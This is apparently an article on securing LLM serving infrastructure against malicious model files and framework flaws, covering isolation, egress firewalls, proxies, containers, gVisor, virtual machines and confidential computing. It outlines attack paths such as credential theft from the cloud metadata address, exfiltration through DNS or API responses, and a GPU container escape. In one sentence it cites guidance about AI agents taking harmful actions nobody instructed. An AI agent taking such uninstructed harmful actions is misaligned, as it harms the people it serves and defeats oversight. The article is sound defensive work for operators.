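The server still has to parse the configuration, tokenizer and chat template, so a reviewed file can exploit a flaw in that code that the reviewer doesn't know about. In January 2026, a reviewer could reasonably have approved a configuration containing `_attn_implementation_internal`, because nobody had reported CVE-2026-4372 yet. Pinning would then have preserved the malicious line.

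Serving offline would probably have stopped that attack, because the malicious kernel was in another repository. But if an engineer had first tested the model on a machine with internet access, the code would have run there, and the kernel could have ended up in a cache that the server later used. Offline mode doesn't help when the model file contains the whole attack, as with SGLang's chat template flaw.

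A review can also go out of date when the software changes. For example, a configuration with the malicious kernel line would have been harmless under versions of Transformers from before the flaw but dangerous after an upgrade. The operator should therefore approve a model only for specific versions of the framework and libraries that load it, and retest it when any of those versions changes.

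## Isolating the process that loads and serves the model

When Pluto Security demonstrated the kernel flaw in Transformers, its test package looked for an AWS credentials file, a private SSH key and a file of environment settings, then contacted an outside website, where a real attacker would have sent the files. The package needed no special privileges, because the engineer loading the model could already read those files and open that connection.

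Isolating the process is meant to keep outside code away from valuable data and prevent it from sending data out. Isolation can't hide users' prompts or the model weights from that code, though, because the serving process has to read them.

### Limits on the machine

Linux checks which user a process runs as before letting it read or change a file. Root can change almost everything, but an account used only to run the model server can't open engineers' home folders or replace installed software. Other programs on the machine should have their own accounts, because a Linux process can usually read the environment variables of any other process running as the same user.

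vLLM's security guide suggests preventing this by mounting `/proc`, the folder where Linux exposes such information, with the option `hidepid=2`. That option hides processes only from other users, so it does nothing when two processes share an account. The guide's other suggestions, separate users or separate containers, do work.

A read-only file system stops outside code from altering installed packages or adding a program that starts again after a reboot. But vLLM must still be able to write to its cache, and some cached files can contain executable code. Malicious code that runs once could therefore leave a copy of itself in the cache, and vLLM would load it at the next start even if the operator had deleted the model it came from. The developers recommend restricting the cache folder to vLLM's account, which keeps out other users but not code that already runs as that account.

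The safest remedy is to start vLLM with an empty cache each time, but it then has to recompile its GPU programs. An operator who can't accept the delay can fill the cache in a trusted build job and copy it in fresh before each start. Most of the caches are in the folder set by `VLLM_CACHE_ROOT`, but if the operator turns off compile caching, the GPU compiler Triton goes back to using `~/.triton/cache`, which also needs to be emptied or replaced before each start.

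A server that loads a reviewed local copy of a model needs neither a hub token nor keys to cloud storage, so it shouldn't have them. For secrets the server does need, vLLM's developers suggest a secrets manager or a mounted file, which keeps the secrets out of environment variables. Code running inside the process can still read any file vLLM can read.

Keeping secrets out of the environment matters most with Ray, because vLLM copies the main process's variables to the workers. Operators can exclude variables by naming them in `ray_non_carry_over_env_vars.json`. This has the same weakness as Transformers' list of forbidden configuration fields, because vLLM copies any secret that somebody adds later and forgets to list. Even a complete list isn't a security boundary, since anyone who can submit work to a Ray cluster can run code on every machine in it. vLLM's developers therefore treat the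 whole cluster as equally trusted.

Even after every stored key is removed from a cloud machine, programs on it can request temporary credentials from a metadata address, 169.254.169.254. The attacker on Sysdig's decoy LMDeploy server tried this first. The operator can give the machine no cloud permissions, block the address in a firewall, or do both. vLLM's `--allowed-media-domains` setting stops clients from making the server fetch an "image" from that address, and `VLLM_MEDIA_URL_ALLOW_REDIRECTS=0` prevents redirects from bypassing the list of allowed domains. Neither setting restricts code already running on the server, because that code can open its own connection.

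### Limits on the network

Egress control limits which addresses a process may connect to. A server with a local model usually needs no internet access, so the operator can block all outgoing connections except the few internal ones it needs. The rule has to be somewhere the process can't change it, such as the host's firewall. A rule in the surrounding network is stronger, because an attacker who gains root on the host can switch off the host's firewall.

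If the server can look up domain names, malicious code can send out stolen text by encoding it in the names it looks up. If the attacker is also an API client, the code needs no outgoing connection, because it can put stolen data in the response to the attacker's next request.

vLLM's developers recommend blocking incoming traffic on every port except the API server's, and letting only trusted machines reach the internal ports. They also advise setting `VLLM_HOST_IP` to a specific address instead of using the default. The firewall rules are still needed with this setting, because PyTorch's TCPStore may listen on all of the machine's addresses anyway. Traffic between the machines is unencrypted, so it should run on a separate network that no other machine can access.

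vLLM's API key leaves some paths unprotected. A reverse proxy that admits only approved paths, such as `/v1/chat/completions`, blocks access to these. If the proxy checks only the path, it will still forward a chat request that contains a malicious video.

The proxy is also a target. The Hacker News' *10-Year-Old NGINX HTTP/2 Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Execute Code on Servers* (2026) reports five flaws with a CVSS score of 9.2 in Nginx, one of the proxies that vLLM's guide names. Researchers showed that one of these flaws, a decade old, could let unauthenticated attackers run code. The proxy therefore needs prompt updates and is best run on a separate machine that has no model files or cloud credentials.

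Tools that the model can use need the same limits. vLLM's `--tool-server demo` option, which is off by default, lets a model run Python in a Docker container. By default, that container may be able to reach the metadata address and PyTorch's internal ports. A prompt can influence the code the model writes, so a client may be able to run code there without exploiting a flaw. A process that can start Docker containers can usually also take control of the host, which is another reason not to enable the option on a public server.

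### A deployment on two machines

Suppose a model is too large for one machine, so the operator runs vLLM on two, a head and a worker, with Ray connecting them. A third machine runs the proxy. The head has the address 10.0.1.11 on the proxy's network and 10.0.2.11 on a private network that it shares only with the worker. Each GPU machine has the model on a read-only disk. These are the only connections the firewalls let anyone open:

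| From | To | Port | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clients | Proxy | 443 | Encrypted requests |
| Proxy | Head, 10.0.1.11 | 8000 | Approved API paths |
| Head, 10.0.2.11 | Worker, 10.0.2.12 | All | Ray, PyTorch and GPU traffic |
| Worker, 10.0.2.12 | Head, 10.0.2.11 | All | Ray, PyTorch and GPU traffic |
| Administrators' gateway | Head and worker | 22 | Maintenance |
| Head and worker | Log server | 6514 | Logs |

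The firewalls block all other traffic, including internet access, DNS lookups and requests to the cloud metadata address. On the head node, the operator sets `VLLM_HOST_IP` to 10.0.2.11 for internal traffic and `--host` to 10.0.1.11 for the API.

All ports are open between the head and the worker because Ray and PyTorch choose some of their ports at start-up. Opening fewer ports would add little protection, since a Ray worker can already run code on the head.

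If a malicious model runs code on the worker, that code can read the data the worker processes and take over the head through Ray. It can't get cloud credentials, download more malware or send data to an outside server. It could still hide data in the model's answers or attack the log server. The log server therefore also needs updates and must not hold keys to anything else.

### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

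An ordinary container gives a process its own view of files, users and networks, but the process still uses the host's kernel. An attacker can escape through a flaw in the kernel or in the software that sets up the container.

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes such an escape in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs (CVE-2025-23266). When a GPU container starts, the toolkit runs a privileged helper program on the host. The helper inherited environment variables from the container image, the package of files the container starts from, and one of these variables could make it load a library from that image. Whoever built the image could therefore take over the host.

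Wiz reported the flaw on 17 May 2025, and Nvidia announced it on 15 July. The flaw affects versions up to 1.17.7, and 1.17.8 fixes it. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* includes a CISA assessment that lists no exploitation, but CISA made that assessment only three days after the announcement.

This attack needs a malicious container image rather than a malicious model, because the helper finishes before vLLM loads a model. An operator who builds images from trusted sources was therefore much less exposed than a cloud provider that runs its customers' images, which is Wiz's main concern. But this was the second serious escape Wiz had found in the toolkit in about a year, which supports its advice to add a stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine, instead of relying on containers alone.

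Operators also weaken container isolation for speed. According to a reply in the forum thread *Benchmarking vllm performance*, vLLM's documentation recommends either `--ipc=host`, which gives a container access to the host's shared memory, or a larger `--shm-size`. The larger size is safer because it keeps the container's shared memory separate from the host's.

gVisor, a sandbox from Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel runs as an ordinary program and answers the application's requests itself. Filters limit what it can ask of the real kernel, so most kernel flaws stay out of reach even if an attacker takes over the sandbox.

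gVisor's protection is weaker for GPUs. According to its *GPU Support* documentation, the sandbox passes approved GPU commands to Nvidia's driver on the host with little change, so an attacker can still exploit a driver flaw in any command that gVisor forwards. The developers tell users to keep the driver up to date. GPU support is also limited to certain driver versions and GPU models, and it may not work on Kubernetes clusters outside Google's cloud.

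gVisor's developers describe the slowdown for GPU programs as negligible but give no figure for language models. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports 2 to 5 milliseconds of extra delay for each new network connection and 20% to 40% slower sequential file reads. Its agents called models hosted elsewhere, so these figures don't cover inference on a GPU. Slower reads would probably lengthen a model server's start-up, when it loads the weights, more than they would delay its answers.

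A virtual machine has its own kernel. With GPU passthrough, the host assigns it a whole GPU, and the driver runs inside the virtual machine. An attacker who exploits a driver flaw then gains control of that machine but not of the host. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) rates full virtualization above gVisor for isolation, because gVisor still relies on the host's operating system. However, virtual machines start more slowly and use more resources.

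*Impact of GPU Virtualization on LLM Inference Performance* (Pan, 2026) compared a virtual machine with bare hardware on Nvidia A100 GPUs. In its preliminary results, the first token took 1.9% to 18.2% longer to arrive in the virtual machine, depending on the model and load, and later tokens were barely slower. With two GPUs, the difference was far larger. The GPUs could not exchange data directly inside the virtual machine, and one common operation that combines their results ran at 1.2 GB/s instead of 14 GB/s.

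Some of that loss may come from the configuration. Nvidia says that virtual machines avoid performance penalties only if their layout matches the physical arrangement of the hardware. On AMD GPUs, dstack, which makes software for running AI workloads, found that virtual machines and bare hardware performed almost the same at moderate load, and that bare hardware performed slightly better at low and high load. These results suggest that a virtual machine slows a model on one GPU only slightly, but that operators should measure the slowdown before spreading a model over several.

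A virtual machine is most useful when the host holds something else that needs protection, such as another customer's model. If a physical machine serves one model and holds no credentials, an attacker gains much less by escaping the container.

### Why confidential computing doesn't stop code inside the enclave

Confidential computing runs a program in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, as NEAR AI did. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with keys the host never has. Recent Nvidia GPUs extend this protection to the data they handle. In a process called attestation, the hardware also signs a record of the software loaded at launch, which a customer can check before sending data.

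If an attacker runs code in the serving framework's process, the hardware treats that code's memory accesses like the framework's own. Attestation doesn't reveal the problem either, because a vulnerable copy of SGLang is still the software the operator promised to run, and an attack after launch doesn't change the launch record. NEAR AI acknowledged this limit after its break-in.

The same limit applies to other sandboxes. gVisor's *Performance Guide* notes that a sandbox may do little for a trusted database, because the users' data is already inside and an attacker doesn't need to break out to reach it. Operators can give customers with sensitive data their own server, so that one intrusion exposes fewer people's prompts. They can also still control an enclave's outbound traffic, because it has to pass through the host.

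Four studies measured how much confidential mode slows language models: *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, 2025), *EnclaveX* (2026), *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026).

| Study | GPU | Reported cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
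| Chrapek | H100 | 4% to 8% less throughput |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | 15.0% and 17.5% less throughput for two models |
| *EnclaveX* | H200 | 35.0% to 62.8% overhead in tokens per second |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | 1% to 3% when well configured, 30% to 40% with standard software |

Wang and colleagues report figures of 17.7% and 21.1%, which they calculated by dividing the difference in speed by the slower result. The table uses their measurements but divides the difference by the normal speed.

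Asad and Grunseid offer a likely reason for such a wide range. Each command that the processor sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In their test, a step of about 181 separate commands took 2.41 times as long as normal, but grouping the commands into one reduced this to 1.04 times. They work for a confidential computing company, and they measured speed without checking whether the protection holds.

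### Which controls would have stopped which flaws

The table below shows how the controls would have affected the main flaws, assuming that the server loads the model from a local folder, the attacker is outside the private network, and the proxy admits only the paths the service needs. "Process limits" means an unprivileged user, a read-only file system and no stored credentials. "Prevented" means that the attacker's code would not have run, and "limited" means that it would have run but done less harm.

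| Flaw | Egress control | Firewall on internal ports | Proxy | Process limits | Virtual machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| vLLM's Nemotron class (CVE-2025-66448) | Prevented | Nothing | Nothing | Limited | Limited |
| Transformers' kernel field (CVE-2026-4372) | Prevented | Nothing | Nothing | Limited | Limited |
| vLLM's registry and fixed `True` (CVE-2026-22807, CVE-2026-27893) | Limited | Nothing | Nothing | Limited | Limited |
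| SGLang's chat template (CVE-2026-5760) | Limited | Nothing | Prevented | Limited | Limited |
| SGLang's broker (CVE-2026-3059) and dumper (CVE-2026-111391) | Limited | Prevented | Nothing | Limited | Limited |
| vLLM's PyNcclPipe (CVE-2025-47277) | Limited | Prevented | Nothing | Limited | Limited |
| llama.cpp's RPC server (CVE-2026-137567) | Limited | Prevented | Nothing | Limited | Limited |
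| LMDeploy's pickle messages (CVE-2026-76850) | Prevented | Nothing | Prevented | Limited | Limited |
| vLLM's video decoding (CVE-2026-22778) | Limited | Nothing | Nothing | Limited | Limited |
| SGLang's logit processor (CVE-2026-7304) | Limited | Nothing | Nothing | Limited | Limited |
| SGLang's file upload (CVE-2026-7302) | Limited | Nothing | Nothing | Prevented | Limited |
| Nvidia's Container Toolkit (CVE-2025-23266) | Limited | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Limited |

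Egress control prevents three of these attacks because the server has to fetch the malicious code or message from elsewhere. It would also have blocked a malicious video supplied as a link, but not one included in the request itself. It helps against the toolkit flaw only if the rule is enforced outside the host, because the attacker controls the host.

The proxy can block the attack through the chat template only if the service doesn't offer reranking, which requires leaving `/v1/rerank` open. A read-only file system stops an attacker from using SGLang's upload flaw to replace a program, though the attacker could still write to any folder that remains writable.

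None of the controls prevents the vLLM registry flaw, the two hardcoded `True` values, the video flaw or the logit processor. For those, the operator has to patch the software, reject the malicious model or turn off the feature.

Confidential computing isn't in the table because it would not have helped against any of the framework or library flaws. It could help with the toolkit flaw in one case, when a customer exploits that flaw to take over a shared host and tries to read another customer's memory.

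### Official guidance and what has been tested

Government guidance supports most of these controls in general terms. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and agencies from seven other countries recommend non-executable weight formats, integrity checks and a registry of approved model versions. They also advise storing outside training data on isolated systems until someone has tested it. According to TechInformed, the agencies also recommend deploying software with the fewest privileges it needs, and warn that GPU drivers and firmware give attackers more to target. They refer security staff to more detailed technical guidance, which for vLLM means its own security guide, where the ports, paths and settings are named.

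NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) addresses a different danger, advanced AI agents taking harmful actions that nobody instructed them to take. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate such agents, but several would also suit a model server, such as monitoring for unexpected activity, keeping evidence, and checking the containment before restarting after an incident. A NIST draft by Hamin (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, defines terms for attacks and defences so that later practice guides can use them consistently.

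The evidence for individual controls is uneven. Wiz showed that a container can fail, and Pluto Security showed what code can reach on an unprotected machine. Several teams have measured the speed of virtual machines and confidential computing. The table's entries are inferred from how each flaw works, not from attacks on a protected server. gVisor's developers similarly infer from its design which kernel flaws it blocks.

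Operators can test much of their own setup without any attack code. These commands, run inside the serving container, should all fail:

```bash
curl --max-time 5 http://169.254.169.254/
curl --max-time 5 https://example.com/
touch /usr/local/test-file
```

Any reply from either address, even an error page, means the process can reach it. The commands also fail if the container doesn't include `curl`, so the operator should read the error messages to rule this out. From a machine outside the private network, a request to port 8000 on the head should also fail, and the proxy should refuse a request for `/version`.
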